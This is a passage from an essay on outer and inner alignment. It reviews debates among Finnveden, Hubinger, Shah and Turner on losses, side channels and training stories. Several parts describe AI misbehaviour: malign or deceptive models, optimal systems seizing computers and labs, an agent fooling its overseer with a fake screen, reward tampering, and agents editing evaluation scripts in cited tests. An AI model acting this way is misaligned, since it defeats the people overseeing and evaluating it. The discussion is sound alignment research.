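Finnveden instead left side channels out. He was responding to Hubinger's view that several proposals based on prediction fail at outer alignment. One would train a model only on technical and scientific questions. Another would train a predictor and then have people study its internals to find out what it had learned. Hubinger worried that perfect prediction would amount to reasoning from a universal prior, which may be malign.

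Finnveden pointed out that imitating a person is also a prediction task, since the model predicts what the person would do and then does it. If relying on prediction makes an objective misaligned, the imitative amplification that Hubinger favoured is misaligned too. Finnveden thought neither objective was misaligned. Different universal priors make different predictions, and optimal performance means the best loss on every data point the model encounters. A malign program has to give a worse answer at some point to use its influence, and from then on it isn't optimal. A model that answers every scientific question correctly cannot use its answers to work against anyone, because any change to an answer would make it wrong.

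On this view, malign priors are an inner alignment problem, because the optimal predictor and one that is waiting to misbehave can look the same on the training data but score differently on the objective. Rohin Shah agreed, but argued more simply that reasoning from a universal prior is a way of learning from limited data, while the definition concerns the best result, which one could identify with the limit of infinite data. Finnveden made an exception for predictions that influence the events they predict.

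Finnveden's argument relies on his definition of optimal performance as a correct answer to each question. That definition places no limits on side channels, so an objective would count as misaligned if a model could take over the world through one. Finnveden therefore proposed ignoring side channels.

Shah thought this left the concept of little use, and he described the difficulty as a choice between two definitions. If the definition includes every channel available to the system, the optimal model takes over the world to give itself easy inputs, so no predictive loss is outer aligned at optimum. If the definition includes only one channel, and nothing a model can do through that channel is dangerous, then every model is safe, even a completely deceptive one that wants to kill as many people as possible. Shah would call such a system safe, but he saw no point in calling it aligned.

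He tested the idea on an image classifier that Finnveden considered outer aligned. He asked whether the loss would still be outer aligned at optimum if somebody swapped the labels so that it rewarded calling dogs cats and cats dogs, or changed them so that it rewarded calling humans gorillas.

If the answer is yes in both cases, the property doesn't depend on whether the loss describes the task people wanted done. If the answer is no in both, worse categories were enough to make the altered losses fail, so the original loss fails too, because its categories could surely be better. If the answers differ, Shah didn't know what the term meant.

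Finnveden replied that the bad classifier is aligned but less competitive than a good one, though he had some sympathy with the view that it makes no sense to talk about a classifier's alignment at all. His reply fits the original definition, which keeps usefulness separate from alignment, and it puts the classifier with swapped labels in the same position as a tree of people who do only arithmetic. It fits Hubinger's later wording less well, because labelling people as gorillas is an action most people would judge bad, and it happens entirely through the official output.

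Showing that a channel is safe may also be hard. Shah could imagine a policy that takes over the world just by classifying images, if it could predict the remote consequences of each label. He added that this policy might still score worse than one that knew all the right labels, which is Finnveden's point about a policy having no freedom to vary its outputs.

Shah and Finnveden ended closer to agreement than they began. Shah described Finnveden's argument as the claim that a short-sighted loss has an optimal policy that ignores long-term consequences. He was more comfortable calling such an objective aligned if it also rewarded the task the designers intended. He accepted that suitable set-ups for a scientific AI probably exist, but doubted they were practical because they seemed to give up many of the benefits. An objective such as "do the best possible science" lacks the protection of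 a short-sighted loss, since a literally optimal system would seize computers, robots and laboratories to do more science.

The disagreement is partly about how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* considers a question-answering system that could do better by kidnapping somebody. If the system is a general intelligence that acts in the world, a utility function that doesn't rule out kidnapping looks incomplete. If it is a narrow tool, people feel that they shouldn't have to mention kidnapping, and that training should produce a system that sticks to its task. The essay proposes deciding the division in advance. Finnveden assigns responsibility for side channels to training and security, while Hubinger assigns it to the loss. Either division is consistent, but if an objective is outer aligned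 by Finnveden's definition, somebody still has to deal with the side channels.

### Can a loss be aligned at all?

Turner would rather not divide up the responsibility, because he thinks that talk of aligned losses is at best a bad habit and at worst nonsense. Suppose somebody announces a loss function that is perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. Turner can think of several things this might mean:

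- An agent can get a low physical loss only if it has in fact written a good novel.
- In some mathematical idealisation, only text that belongs in a good novel minimises the loss.
- Training on the loss, with a particular set-up, produces a language model that people can easily prompt to write good novels.

These are an embedded claim, a Cartesian claim and a claim about training, and any of them can be true without the others. A loss could have only good novels as its mathematical optimum and still fail to train a novelist. For a model that can overwrite the loss, the embedded claim is false however good the formula is. Turner also asks which idealisation the Cartesian claim refers to, a question that also comes up when trying to write down GPT-3's objective.

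He argues more broadly that people don't need an aligned loss in any of these senses. A loss shapes a network as a chisel shapes stone, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't want the dog to spend its life lifting its paws, although that would earn the most treats. The treats are useful because of the behaviour they build up, and the trainer stops giving them for paw-lifting long before the dog could exploit the rule.

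Turner similarly argues that the brain's reward circuitry is not outer aligned with human values. He cites a medical report of a woman who had an electrode in her brain to relieve pain. She found stimulating it pleasurable and did so for days on end, neglecting her family and her health. Yet people grow up caring about their families, so a reward that would be disastrous at its optimum can help produce good values. This is evidence that an aligned optimum isn't necessary, though it is weaker evidence about AI systems, which learn from different data by different rules.

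Turner adds that researchers have never found an outer-aligned objective for any real-world task, even for making diamonds or for copying one strawberry and then stopping. He concludes that they were looking for something they didn't need, though one could also conclude that alignment is very hard. He makes an exception for tasks like chess, where code can check the result, and there he is happy to reward wins and rely on training to produce good play.

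The formal definition, "every model with the lowest value of L is trying to do what we want", is still a definite claim once somebody specifies the models, the channels and the loss, apart from the usual vagueness about what people want. The claim is false for nearly every loss on the readings that include side effects. Turner's criticism is most convincing against people who call a loss aligned without specifying all three.

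Considering the optimum can also help in understanding training that stops well short of it. If people rate pleasing answers above true ones, asking what would get the highest rating is an easy way to notice a pressure that acts throughout training. But knowing that a tic-tac-toe program could overwrite its reward is little help in understanding a program that has no means of doing so.

Christiano, commenting on a draft of Turner's essay, suggested a more modest standard. The reward only has to correlate with how good an action is, across the situations the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two differ. This standard doesn't require a perfect optimum, but it still depends on how much of the world the agent can reach and predict.

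### Training stories

Hubinger has moved some way towards Turner's position. He came to think that the "biggest mistake" in the original terminology was its assumption that the way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned loss function and then train a model that optimises for it. He now prefers what he calls training stories. Each consists of a training goal, which is a mechanistic description of the model that the developers hope to get, and a training rationale, which explains why training will produce that model and not some other. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* (2022) applies the method to existing proposals for safe advanced AI.

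The older terms, outer and inner alignment, still apply in the special case where the training goal is "a model that optimises for this loss". Outer alignment is then the problem of finding a loss for which that goal would be desirable, and inner alignment is the problem of finding a rationale that leads to such a model. But developers can choose a different goal. When people argued about GPT-3's objective, Hubinger answered that this was the wrong question. He would instead ask what GPT-3's training story was, and whether the rationale was good enough to rule out alternatives such as a deceptive model.

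For the rain forecaster, the training goal might be a network that detects clouds and turns them into a probability, without representing the training computer internally. The rationale could be that the supervised gradient doesn't reward changing a label, that the network can't write to the weather records, and that a network this small has no spare capacity. An engineer can check these claims because they are about a particular machine and update rule. Nobody has to decide whether the "real" loss is the formula or the number in memory, although the rationale must include an explanation of why the two will agree throughout training.

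The distinction matters again if the training goal mentions the loss. "A model that optimises for this loss" could mean one that optimises the output of the formula or one that optimises the value stored in the register, so developers who write that as their goal haven't yet specified what they want to build.

Turner and Hubinger used an example about gold coins to explore how much the loss still matters. Turner watches through one-way glass as an agent runs through mazes, and presses a reward button whenever it reaches a coin. The agent could fool him by replacing the window with a screen that showed it touching gold while it touched silver, so the reward isn't safe to maximise. But if training happens to produce an agent that cares about gold coins, that agent has no reason to install the screen.

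Turner wrote Hubinger's side of this exchange, and Hubinger approved it as a reasonable representation. In it, Hubinger accepts that the story would work if training produced such an agent. But he expects that the developers would need more reward data to rule out an agent that likes silver coins equally well, and possibly to discourage deception during training. He therefore thinks they should still worry in practice about inputs that fool the person at the window. Turner considers this version of outer alignment quite lax and largely compatible with his own views, because the reward now only has to teach the right goal in training.

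### Recent arguments and tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses both readings. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* assumes the embedded reading when it argues that the best policy for a reinforcement learner is to take control of the memory that holds its rewards. Turner's 2025 prediction about reward optimizers also depends on the embedded reading, because only interference with the reward signal itself would prove him wrong.

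Evaluators who test language models by prompting them usually assume something closer to the Cartesian reading. They try a fixed set of prompts and declare the model aligned if none of them produces a forbidden response. Formally, if O is the set of forbidden input-output pairs, a model f is aligned when f(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O. This defines an aligned model rather than an aligned loss, but it has the same weakness that Ofer found in Hubinger's definition. A model that gives only permitted answers would pass every test even if it attacked the computer while computing them.

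Such a test can miss problems even when the model has no side effects. Fine-tuning a language model on a few examples, even harmless ones, can remove its safeguards. An update depends on a network's weights and not only on its outputs, so two networks that no test of present outputs can distinguish, because they answer every prompt identically, may answer differently after the same update.

Explaining the tampering experiments requires both readings, because their objectives fail in different places. In the tests by Prasad and colleagues, the public score favoured a shortcut in the data, so the objective had the wrong optimum as written, and securing the computer wouldn't have helped. In the tests by Atinafu and Cohen, the weakness was that the agents could edit the evaluation script. The external copy changed neither the formula nor the agents, but it stopped the agents from altering the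 number that the researchers read, so the optimum was the same under the embedded reading as under the Cartesian one.
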